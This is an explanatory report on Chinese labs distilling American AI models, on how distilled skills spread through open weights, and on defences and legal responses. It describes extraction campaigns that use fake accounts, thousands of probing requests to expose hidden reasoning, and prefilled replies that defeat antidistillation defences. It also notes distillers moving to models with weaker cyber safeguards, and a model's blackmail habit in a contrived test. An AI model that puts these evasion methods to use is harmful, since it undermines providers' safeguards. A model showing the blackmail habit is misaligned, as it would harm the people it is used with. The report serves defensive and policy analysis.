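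Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued more broadly in June against the idea that most Chinese progress depends on American models. Millidge accepts that distilled text is an excellent way to start reinforcement learning, but argues that the large gains come afterwards, from the model's own attempts. A company without a teacher model could have its own model try each problem many times and train on the best attempts, which works but takes more computing power. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero that a model could learn to reason without any worked examples.

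This is a strong argument that distillation isn't necessary, but a weaker argument that it matters little. R1-Zero needed a very large base model and millions of attempts, and Chinese companies are short of computing power, which training on a teacher model's examples saves. The balance between imitation and later training also varies by skill, as it did for Olmo 3.

Millidge adds that the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to score them, which a company has to do for itself. But Anthropic says that distillers asked Claude for help with both, so a closed model can save a company some of this work.

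Millidge also points out that American developers pay human experts for worked solutions, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. He sees this as another form of distillation, and thinks Chinese companies copy models instead mainly because it is cheaper. The blog Interconnected (a different publication from Interconnects), whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, gives some support to this. It reports that China has no developed industry selling such data to AI companies, and that one team said it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. Its author expects such an industry to appear if demand grows, and so regards losing access to American models as a temporary setback.

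The forecast's explanation of which companies depend on distillation now looks doubtful. The author wrote that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil out of desperation, while labs inside large technology companies have their own data and need distillation far less. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign by far, and Xiaomi of a smaller one, so having plenty of other data doesn't stop a company from distilling. But a company can distil heavily without needing to, and the forecast of a brief setback might still hold.

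### Why the narrowing gap cannot identify the cause

The gap between the best American and Chinese models may help settle the dispute. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from an American think tank, tracks this gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP read most of the values off a chart by eye, so they are approximate. The table lists them alongside the distillation that the agencies and Anthropic have described.

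| Date or models compared | American lead in points | Distillation described |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 | None this early |
| January 2025 | About 3 | DeepSeek, since at least late 2024 |
| November 2025 | About 9 | Moonshot from mid-2025, with Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun by late 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, 2026 | 5 | The much larger campaigns of spring and summer 2026 |

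Most of the narrowing in the American lead had happened by January 2025, before most of the known distillation campaigns began. The lead then grew during 2025, when more Chinese companies were distilling. Distillation is very unlikely to have held those companies back, so changes in the lead are not a reliable measure of its effect.

More likely, the figures are poorly suited to the question. The American lead depends on American progress as much as Chinese progress, so it shrinks when American developers go a few months without a major release and grows when they release something better. DeepSeek also released R1 in January 2025, so a measurement from that month favors the Chinese side. No distillation campaigns are known from 2023, but Chinese companies may already have been training on ChatGPT's answers, many of which were available online.

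Companies can also catch up by copying ideas without copying outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, AlphaFold 2, within seven months while knowing only the outline of its design. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and may have used about half the computing power. Similarly, several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Some of them may have trained on OpenAI's answers, but they would have known where to spend their effort just from seeing that the approach worked.

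SCSP accepts that "convergence does not establish causation", and that Chinese companies have made real advances in engineering. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists other ways Chinese models draw on American resources, including smuggled chips, purchased practice environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up everyday work. MiniMax, for example, used Claude Code to write and check its own software. All of these factors could improve Chinese models alongside distillation, and a benchmark score does not separate their effects.

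Even complete records might not give a single percentage for distillation's share of progress, because the gain from distillation can depend on whether a company also uses reinforcement learning. Suppose a model scores 20 with neither, 30 with reinforcement learning alone, 50 with distillation alone, and 80 with both. Distillation adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after reinforcement learning, so its share of the 60-point gain is half or five sixths, depending on the order. Anyone who calls distillation "the main reason" for Chinese progress therefore needs to specify what Chinese companies would have done without it.

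### Comparing progress before and after losing access

A more useful test would compare a company's progress before and after it lost access to American models, alongside a similar company that kept its access. The second company is needed because progress might slow for everyone at once, for example if chips became scarcer. If a company's models had been gaining 10 points every six months and gained only 6 after the cut-off, while those of the comparison company went from 10 to 9, the loss of access would account for about 3 points:

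(10 − 6) − (10 − 9) = 3

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would be hard to carry out. Anthropic's account bans barely interrupted Alibaba's access. A company that does lose access to Claude can turn to GPT, Gemini or an open-weight model, and can keep training on the answers it has saved. A model released a month after the cut-off may have finished most of its training beforehand. Only a handful of Chinese companies are comparable, and most of them may be distilling the same teachers.

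American export controls may have created a partial test of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. According to Chen and Li, export controls temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. If the controls also cut off resellers, Chinese companies would have temporarily lost access to the newest Claude models. But they could still have used older Claude models and other companies' models, so the test would measure only the value of the newest teacher. That would still help check Lambert's view that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

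The competing views predict different results from a longer and more complete cut-off. If Millidge is right, a company would fall behind for some months while it hired experts and generated its own examples, then improve at close to its old pace. If distillation is the core of the company's strategy, it would keep falling further behind, because each new American release would contain skills it could no longer copy and had not learned to develop itself.

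## From closed model to open weights to everyone else

A company that loses access to Claude may still be able to learn from it indirectly if someone else has trained a model on Claude's answers and published the weights. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes such a chain, in which Chinese companies allegedly extract abilities from American closed models and release open-weight models, which Western companies then lawfully use to train their own. Each step has at least one reported case, but nobody has traced a single skill through the whole chain.

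### From a closed model to its student

The first link is distillation, which gives the student model part of the teacher's skill without most of its safeguards. Fine-tuning can take less than a day, though building a product around the resulting model takes months. The teacher's owner has more control here than at any later link because it can ban accounts, hide reasoning traces and enforce its terms against customers it can identify.

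Alibaba's campaign matters most for further spread because Alibaba publishes many of its models. Anthropic says that Claude's traces helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anyone can download several Qwen 3.5 models, including one with 397 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 models trained on Claude's traces are public, because Alibaba has long published some Qwen models and kept others, such as its Max series, for its own API, and Anthropic doesn't say which models it means.

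The dates also need explaining. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, but the 151 million exchanges Anthropic counted took place between May and July. Anthropic says the campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6, which also came out in February, and Opus 4.7. If the claim about Qwen 3.5 is right, Alibaba must have used a small early batch of traces, drawn on an older Claude model, or trained later versions of Qwen 3.5 on the later traces. The claim is therefore least certain for Qwen 3.5, the generation whose open weights are easiest to confirm.

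A more recent case rests on unnamed sources. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story about a report in The Information, says that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, both released in October.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) includes a test of these models on 69 tasks in speeding up code for AI chips. Astra solved 63 on average, Kimi K3 55.75 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.5. Moonshot's newer model closed about 66% of the gap between its predecessor and Astra. This is consistent with successful distillation, but Moonshot may also have improved its own training, and the test covers one narrow skill.

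### Publishing the student

Publishing the student model's weights gives its capabilities to anyone who wants them as soon as the upload finishes, though it doesn't make the model more capable. How much of the distilled capability spreads depends on which version the developer publishes. Distillation mostly happens after pretraining, so a company that released only its base model would keep to itself much of what it had copied. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's paper on an earlier model, announces the release of the fully trained version, which includes whatever Moonshot's training after pretraining added.

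The owner of the original teacher has no say at this stage, and the student's developer can run checks only before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026 with closed weights and planned to publish them a week later, after outsiders had tested the model's safety. If the testers had found a serious problem, the company could have delayed the release. Once the weights are public, people can use them without an account that the company could ban, and it has no logs of that use to search.

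Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the first Inkling model, with 975 billion parameters, needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory even when compressed, or four of Nvidia's B300 chips. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and less if compressed. Distilling a large open-weight model into a small one therefore weakens this last limit too.

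Many developers build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These adaptations range from hobby projects to commercial products, so the figure measures how widely people use Qwen but is weak evidence of how much skill they took from it.

### Publishing the teacher's answers

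A distiller can also publish the answers used for training. Muennighoff and colleagues published their 1,000 Gemini traces, so anyone can now fine-tune a model on the same text without a Google account. Google could stop showing traces to new customers, but it could not remove the published ones from other people's computers.

Closed models used to write most of the public model-generated data for fine-tuning. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023 to 98%* (2026) examined 27 widely used public fine-tuning datasets and recorded which models had written them. American models, mainly OpenAI's, generated 82% of the rows in the 2023 datasets. Chinese models generated 98% of the rows in the 2025 datasets, and DeepSeek-R1 had become the usual teacher model for reasoning.

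One very large Nvidia dataset dominates the 2025 figure, but the Chinese share is still 88% without it. These percentages are rough because a row can be anything from a short instruction to a long reasoning trace. The direction is still clear enough, and the likely reason is that R1 shows its full reasoning and its licence allows people to train on it. Closed models may still have influenced these datasets through their Chinese teacher models, but counting rows can't detect that.

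### When the student becomes a teacher

An open-weight student may be less capable than the closed model it was distilled from, but it is much easier to distill. Anyone who runs it can see its complete reasoning traces and its probabilities for every word, which makes on-policy distillation possible. No provider can limit the number of queries or alter the answers sent to suspicious accounts. For training some students, this access will be more useful than the closed model's greater capability.

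The clearest example of a second-generation teacher comes from an American company, Thinking Machines Lab. It pretrained its first model, Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from "open-weights models including Kimi K2.5", according to the training section of its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), reproduced in traeai's *Inkling* (2026). The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing power used after pretraining, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning.

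The Kimi data was used at the start of post-training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it in the "final training phase", which is accurate only for post-training as a whole. The table compares the two models with a leading closed one, using scores in percent from Inkling's model card.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 (a teacher) | Inkling (the student) | Claude Fable 5 |
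|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 87.9 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.4 | 29.7 | 53.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 51.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified, factual recall | 36.9 | 43.9 | 68.3 |
| FORTRESS, refusing harmful requests | 54.1 | 78.0 | 96.0 |

Inkling matched its teacher in science and beat it at command-line work by 12.5 points, about five months after Moonshot's paper. A student model's safeguards depend on its own developer. As the last row shows, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling to refuse more harmful requests than Kimi K2.5 did, but a less careful company could have trained it to refuse fewer.

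The evidence that Kimi K2.5 was used to train Inkling is strong. Claude may belong at the front of this chain, but the evidence that it was used to train Kimi K2.5 is mostly circumstantial. In February Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, but it did not say which Moonshot model had been trained on the answers.

Official disclosure did not help much here. The European Union requires developers to complete a form that includes a question about which models generated their synthetic data. In *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab answered "internal models and third party models" and named none, although it named Kimi K2.5 in its announcement the same day.

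Other companies build on a published model's weights. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson saying in March that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2. About two months after Moonshot published the weights, Cursor inherited everything in them, including any skill Moonshot had distilled from someone else's model.

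Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a narrower case. The Qwen model had answered in Thai, a related language, when asked to translate into Lao. Together AI trained it on Kimi K3.1 Pro's translations, and it reached 93% of Kimi's score without losing its ability in Thai. If Kimi K3.1 Pro did learn from GPT-6 Astra, this Qwen model is two distillation steps from Astra and was trained within weeks of Kimi's release. But Kimi may well have learned Lao from other sources. Together AI also has an interest in reporting a good result, because it sells the training service it was demonstrating.

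| Link | Who reports it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 | Anthropic, from its logs | Good on the collection, weaker on which models used it |
| GPT-6 Astra to Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Unnamed people, at second hand | Weak without records |
| Gemini to a public set of 1,000 traces | The researchers who made it | Strong |
| Kimi K2.5 to Inkling | Inkling's developer | Strong |
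| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | A Cursor employee | Strong, though Cursor used the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro to Qwen3.8-27B | Together AI | Strong on the training, but the score is the seller's own |

The evidence is best where the developer had permission and no reason to hide what it did. Uncertainty also builds up along a chain, so someone who is 80% sure of each of three links, with independent evidence for each, can be only 51% sure of all three.

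### How outsiders infer a model's descent

When a developer doesn't say whether it distilled another model, outsiders have to look for signs in the model itself. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it, but the answer is weak evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 sometimes answers in English that it is Claude, which many people take as a sign that it was distilled from Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes answers in Chinese that it is DeepSeek, which by the same reasoning would suggest that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek.

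A 2026 experiment showed how such answers can arise. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from six teacher models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed any example that named a model or an AI company and fine-tuned other models, the students, on the rest. They then asked each student 22 questions about identity, repeating each question eight times.

When fine-tuned on another model's answers, Olmo 3 learned to name that model's developer, although the answers never mentioned it. The 32-billion-parameter base version called itself a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers. Fine-tuning on human-written answers raised this to 45.5%, while fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers raised it to 70.5%. After fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on the human-written answers.

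The researchers attribute this to the base model's pretraining data, which already contained a great deal of text about chatbots. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and includes conversations in which Claude introduces itself. A model can learn from such text to associate Claude's writing style with the name Claude. Fine-tuning on Claude's prose then leads the model to call itself Claude too. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers in broken "caveman" English, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three student models they tested.

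Stray AI text on the web can therefore make a model name a company whose outputs its developer never collected, as the 45.5% figure for human-written answers shows. The students also mostly named older models that the web discusses more, so the test can point to the wrong teacher within a family. The test also misses real students, because GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 left little trace in Olmo 3 and a developer can train its model to identify itself correctly.

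A student model's use of its teacher's name is also weak evidence of what else it learned. After training on Claude's answers, one large Qwen 3.5 model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, but it still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China every time the researchers asked, while Claude hedged. The researchers ran each setup only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

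Tests of style look at word choice across many answers. Suppose a teacher prefers one of two interchangeable words 60% of the time, where unrelated models split evenly, and its student does so 55% of the time. Over n choices, the student's excess measured in standard errors is

z = (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.50 / √n) = 0.1√n

Detecting the habit at a fairly demanding threshold of z = 4 takes 1,600 choices. If a second-generation student keeps half of the habit, at 52.5%, detection takes 6,400 choices, and halving it again in a third generation would raise that to 25,600. The signal gets harder to find with each generation, but anyone with access to the model can generate that much text.

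The test's weak point is its assumption that unrelated models split evenly. If the phrases ChatGPT prefers are common on the web, models that never trained directly on its outputs will tend to use them too. A fair test would compare the suspect model with models that were trained on the same web pages but not distilled, which outsiders rarely have. More text strengthens the evidence that the suspect resembles the teacher, but does not help explain the resemblance.

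When two models' weights are both public, outsiders can compare them to check whether one model was built on the other. Models trained from different random starting points have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy stays close to its original, so the comparison can give nearly conclusive evidence. It doesn't work for distillation, because the student starts from its own weights.

A model's odd habits may be a better guide to which model taught it than its style is. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined habits that Gemini had after supervised fine-tuning and other models did not. They traced two of them, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples. Having a different teacher model answer some small sets of prompts removed the habits,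 but deleting those prompts did not. This experiment comes closer to showing cause than any comparison of style, but it requires the training data and the means to retrain the model.

### Whether skills fade or build up

Copies of copies might be expected to get worse. Suppose every student would score S without a teacher, the original teacher scores T, and each link passes on a share r of the teacher's lead. After m links the student scores

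S + rᵐ(T − S)

With S at 40, T at 90 and r at 0.7, successive students score 75, 64.5 and about 57. But developers usually train the student further. If each adds g points of its own, a student of a teacher scoring x reaches

S + r(x − S) + g

In this example, 15 points exactly make up for what each copy loses, and anything above that produces students better than their teachers. With only 10 points, the scores would fall to 85, 81.5 and 79, and continue towards 73.

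DeepSeek's work on R1 included a short chain of this kind. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's traces to help start R1's training, then trained its base model on outputs from a partly trained R1. The resulting model matched R1-Zero at competition maths.

Little of the skill was lost, partly because DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning between the first two models and discarded wrong solutions before training the third. If someone can check the answers, filtering the solutions of a teacher model that is right 74% of the time can leave training data that is almost entirely correct. This all happened inside one company and the scores are for one kind of maths, so a chain of separate companies might lose more.

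Skills without such a check are more likely to fade. Grading millions of answers for historical accuracy or good judgement is expensive, so mistakes pass to the next student. Rare knowledge can also be lost, because a fact that few of the teacher's answers mention may be missing from the ones a distiller collects, and later students can't recover it from that data. Researchers call the extreme result of repeating this process "model collapse". Fresh human text or a second teacher can replace some of what is lost.

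Unwanted traits, by contrast, can pass down the chain even when developers filter the data, and a developer three links down would not know which ones to look for.

Inkling is an example of how much a developer can improve a model after copying. Its average score on a set of reasoning tests kept out of training rose from 0.264 after imitation to 0.356 at release, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). The improvement took more than 30 million attempts at practice tasks. The score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of attempts grew by the same factor, so later gains took far more attempts than early ones.

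That expense affects who can continue the chain. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, argues that the resources needed for the full version of this later training are rapidly making it less accessible. If so, a few well-funded companies will keep producing students that rival their teachers. Most other developers will do little beyond copying, and their models will probably be good at the skills they targeted and weaker at others.

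### Contracts and recall

A closed developer's terms of service bind only the customers who accept them. If Alibaba breaks Anthropic's terms, Anthropic can in principle sue Alibaba, but a start-up that downloads Alibaba's Qwen has not agreed to those terms. Copyright can bind people who never signed a contract, but it gives little protection to text that a model wrote. Sequoia Capital points out the odd result that an American company may train on Kimi's outputs but may not use GPT's or Claude's in the same way.

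Each new developer also sets its own licence. Digital Applied reports that Kimi K2.5's licence requires products earning more than $20 million a month to display the model's name, and that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Cursor did so. Inkling is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with few conditions. To object to a product built on Inkling, Anthropic would have to show that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, that some of Claude's skill passed through Kimi to Inkling, and that the law gives it a claim against a company it has never dealt with.

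Recalling a model is harder still, because copies on other people's machines would keep working even if a court ordered Alibaba to withdraw it and a hosting site deleted its page. Destroying every copy of a student would still leave the models trained on its outputs, which have their own weights and may not have been trained on any text from the original teacher.

The supply of new models is easier to interrupt. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, with no final policy announced. Such restrictions would deprive Western companies of the next Qwen or Kimi as a teacher, but the companies could keep using and distilling models they had already downloaded.

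## Whether defences can close the channel

Nobody can recall a distilled model once copies are public, so a closed developer has to act before or while someone collects its model's answers. It can refuse to give a distiller an account, detect the account later, reveal less in each answer, or keep its best model off general sale. All of these measures also affect honest customers, because a distiller wants much the same answers as they do.

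### Identity checks and regional limits

A provider can refuse customers in some countries and require others to prove who they are. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, want light identity checks, like those banks use against money laundering, on API customers generally and especially on high-volume ones.

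Anthropic gives no figures for how many distillers its checks stop. In the campaigns it describes, regional limits seem mainly to have changed where the traffic appeared to come from. Most of the accounts Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Identity checks should do more, because they make every fake account more expensive and resellers need thousands. They don't help much when someone has stolen the key to a genuine account. Anthropic says resellers often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. In a separate hacking case, criminals used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a check on the key's rightful owner would have found nothing wrong.

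Checking customers takes up honest users' time and reduces their privacy, and people in excluded countries lose access even if they have nothing to do with AI development. Checking only suspicious or very active accounts spares most customers, but the provider must be able to tell which accounts those are.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

The simplest sign of distillation would be an account that sends far too many requests. Anthropic's figures show why limiting requests per account does little to stop distillation. The last column is calculated from Anthropic's totals.

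| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A coding agent sends a request at each step of its work, so one programmer can generate hundreds a day. A request limit strict enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would also have stopped almost every paying customer.

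Providers therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic searches account data for signs of reseller networks and runs classifiers trained to recognise requests meant to extract Claude's abilities. It also tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, so that it can ban them together.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when distillers are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of the distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. It would flag 900 distillers and 990 honest customers. Checking groups of accounts together reduces this problem, since few honest customers share payment details, timing and wording with hundreds of other accounts. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers when it launched Fable 5 but has not given their error rates.

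Detection is better at identifying who is distilling than at stopping them. Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready. Detection also can't cover transcripts that a developer buys from someone else, and it requires the provider to keep and examine customers' requests, which some businesses pay to avoid.

### Hiding the reasoning

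A provider that can't keep a distiller out can show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. This removes much of what a student model could imitate while still giving customers the answer, though student models can learn something from answers and summaries.

Hiding the trace works only as long as the model doesn't reveal it some other way. The developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A 99% rejection rate would still have left it with about 120 working techniques, so the average success rate is a poor measure of how secure the trace is.

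Anthropic later introduced a control called preserved thinking with Fable 5.1. It stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, adds that Anthropic strengthened the isolation between its models. Neither source measures how much less a distiller now obtains.

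These controls also make work harder for honest developers. Agent software often shortens or corrects the conversation so far, and preserved thinking restricts this, which is presumably why Anthropic applied it only to new accounts. Customers who see only a summary of the trace also have a harder time finding where the model went wrong. But most customers are paying for the answer and can do without the trace, so hiding the trace harms them less than making the answer worse.

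### Altering answers so that they teach less

Some researchers have tried to change the teacher model's text so that a person can still use it but a student model learns little from it. They have trained teachers to write such text, rewritten reasoning traces afterwards, and altered the teacher's word choices during generation.

Antidistillation sampling, published in 2025, is an example of altering word choice. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. For each possible next word w, it estimates how much training on that word would harm the stand-in, and calls this h(w). It then changes the teacher's probability q(w) to

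q′(w) ∝ q(w) · exp(λ h(w))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "rest", "wait" and "leave" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If λh is 1 for "wait" and 0 for the others, the new probabilities are about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. The teacher now writes "wait" twice as often, and a student that copies it learns a slightly wrong habit. With λ at 0 nothing changes.

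The method looked promising in its original test, where student accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. But that test, like nearly all others, assumed a naive distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a June 2026 paper from ETH Zurich, tests defences against a distiller who tries harder. It considers how many queries and how many different questions the distiller has, as well as the interface, meaning what the API lets a customer send, what the provider does to the output, and what it returns. It sets no limit on what the distiller does on its own computers, since the provider can't prevent it.

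The experiments used the original setup of 5,231 grade-school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. They tested five strengths of the defence, all of which left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

| Distiller | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Asks each question once and trains on everything | At the stronger settings, worse than with no distillation at all |
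| Also tidies the collected text | Better than with no distillation at every setting |
| Also makes at least twice as many queries | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
| Makes as many queries as an honest user would need | Near-complete recovery at the stronger settings |
| Can also write the opening of the teacher's reply, with a large query allowance | Almost full recovery at every setting |

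Here "full recovery" means the accuracy the student would have reached if the provider had used no defence.

The basic difficulty, shown in the fourth row, is that a provider can't make the teacher worse for distillers without giving honest users a reason to repeat their queries, as distillers do. If the altered teacher solves a problem with probability a, an honest user needs 1/a attempts on average to get a correct answer, or about 1.4 when a is 0.7. Harder problems and stronger defences both raise that number, and a distiller can make as many attempts as an honest user without looking unusual.

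The extra queries are also cheap for a company. Good questions are harder to find, which is one reason the ETH Zurich researchers count queries and questions separately.

This experiment doesn't prove that altering answers always fails. The distiller could tell which maths answers were wrong and ask again, but on open-ended work neither a distiller nor an honest user can check so easily. The defence might work better there, but it would also do more harm to honest users, who wouldn't notice the worse answers. The researchers also used small models and tested only one method, but they cite concurrent work in which a student model that gave more weight to the most useful examples also got past such defences much more easily than standard tests implied.

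Some APIs let customers write the opening of a reply, an ordinary feature that developers use to keep answers in a fixed format. DeepSeek's API still offers it, while Anthropic removed it from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A defence tested on one API can therefore fail on another, or on the same API after an update. The researchers argue that a provider that doesn't know this may be worse off than one with no defence, because it will stop looking for a better defence.

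Providers already alter some of what they return. According to the ETH Zurich paper, leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code tool showed that the API was adding fake tool descriptions to some sessions, which could spoil a dataset collected from them. Altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the American security agencies recommend, protects most customers. But a customer the provider wrongly suspects gets worse answers without being told, and has less chance to complain than one whose account it has closed.

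### Watermarks that reveal later use

A watermark can help to prove distillation afterwards, but doesn't prevent it. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key at each point in the text to split the possible next words into two new random halves, and makes its model slightly favour one of them. Readers would not normally notice this. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference, and the provider can then look for it in the student's output.

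Tests of a model's style are unreliable partly because unrelated models may share favourite phrases. A watermark avoids this problem because the split is random, so an unrelated model should choose words from the favoured half 50% of the time. If a student does so 52% of the time, the calculation used for word choice gives z = 4 after 10,000 words. Anyone with access to the student can generate that many words in minutes.

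The difficult part is getting the preference into the student. Its size depends on how much of the student's training text carried the mark and how much other training came afterwards. The ETH Zurich researchers describe watermarking but did not test it, so their results don't show how well a watermark would survive in a commercial model. A positive result also wouldn't show how the marked text got there, since the student's developer might have used fake accounts or trained on marked text that other people had posted online.

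Watermarking only slightly changes the wording that honest users see, although a company that trains on the text with permission will also end up with the watermark in its model. How much the provider benefits depends on what it can do with proof that a model was trained on its outputs.

### Selling the strongest models only to vetted customers

The most restrictive defence is to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. All the campaigns it caught targeted models sold to the public.

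This is what one would expect if restricted access works, but the evidence is thin. Distillers could get most of what they wanted from Claude Opus, so they had little reason to try models that were harder to access. Anthropic can also only report the attempts it noticed. If the capability gap between restricted models and others grows, stealing a vetted customer's credentials will become more worthwhile.

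Limiting access to an approved group also reduces developers' revenue. They pay for training largely through subscriptions and API fees, so every customer they exclude makes the next model harder to fund. Researchers outside the group lose a useful tool. A developer can limit these losses by restricting only certain subjects. For biology, Anthropic expects to combine filters on the most dangerous content with trusted-access programmes for people with a good reason to need that content.

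Protecting one model may simply send distillers to another. Zhipu first tried to collect hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, which has stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. Those safeguards made the results so much worse that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees turn to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

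How well a skill is protected therefore depends partly on the least guarded model that is nearly as good at it. Suppose three models score 90, 87 and 70 on hacking tasks. If only the first has strong safeguards, a distiller can switch to the second and lose 3 points. If the first two both have them, the distiller has to use the third and loses 20. A company gains much less from adding safeguards alone than it would if its closest rivals added them too, and it also has to guard its own older models. One of the two models that Zhipu switched to was Anthropic's.

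This is a single case, reported by a company whose product it makes look good. Fable's cyber safeguards cover only one kind of request, so they don't show that the model resists distillation in general. The White House and the security agencies say that Moonshot distilled Fable for Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report includes only one distillation case involving Fable, which appears to be Zhipu's. But Anthropic published only a selection of its cases, so the omission doesn't show that the agencies were wrong.

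### Contracts, courts and shared warnings

A provider can enforce its terms of service by closing an account, and might sue for breach of contract. Suing a developer in China is rarely practical. Wildeford and Bearman suggest going after the resellers, which stay in business because the legal risk is low. Some of them may be within reach of American or allied courts.

Other legal claims are less certain. Copyright offers little protection to text that a model wrote. Trade secret law would bring stronger remedies. For example, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 lets the president sanction foreigners who benefit from serious trade secret theft or give the thieves significant technical support, a group that might include resellers. The government first used the act in February 2026. Wildeford and Bearman favour using it against distillation, but acknowledge that treating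 a model's collected outputs as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. Just Security considers the trade secret claim too unsettled to be the main one. It thinks anti-hacking law may fit the use of false credentials better, though an indictment of someone in China would be hard to enforce.

Companies can also warn one another. A network that one provider bans is probably using other providers too, and Anthropic says it shares what it learns with industry partners and the authorities. In its April memo, the White House promised to help with this and to develop best practices. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expects such steps to make some difference but not to stop Chinese developers, and compares them to America's ineffective responses to 20 years of intellectual property theft. He considers limits on chip exports the government's most effective tool, but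 the memo did not mention strengthening them.

### Sanctions and bills in Congress

The most developed proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced on 15 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that have carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fake accounts for them. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their assets in the United States. The bill would also create a confidential channel for companies to report attacks to the Commerce Department.

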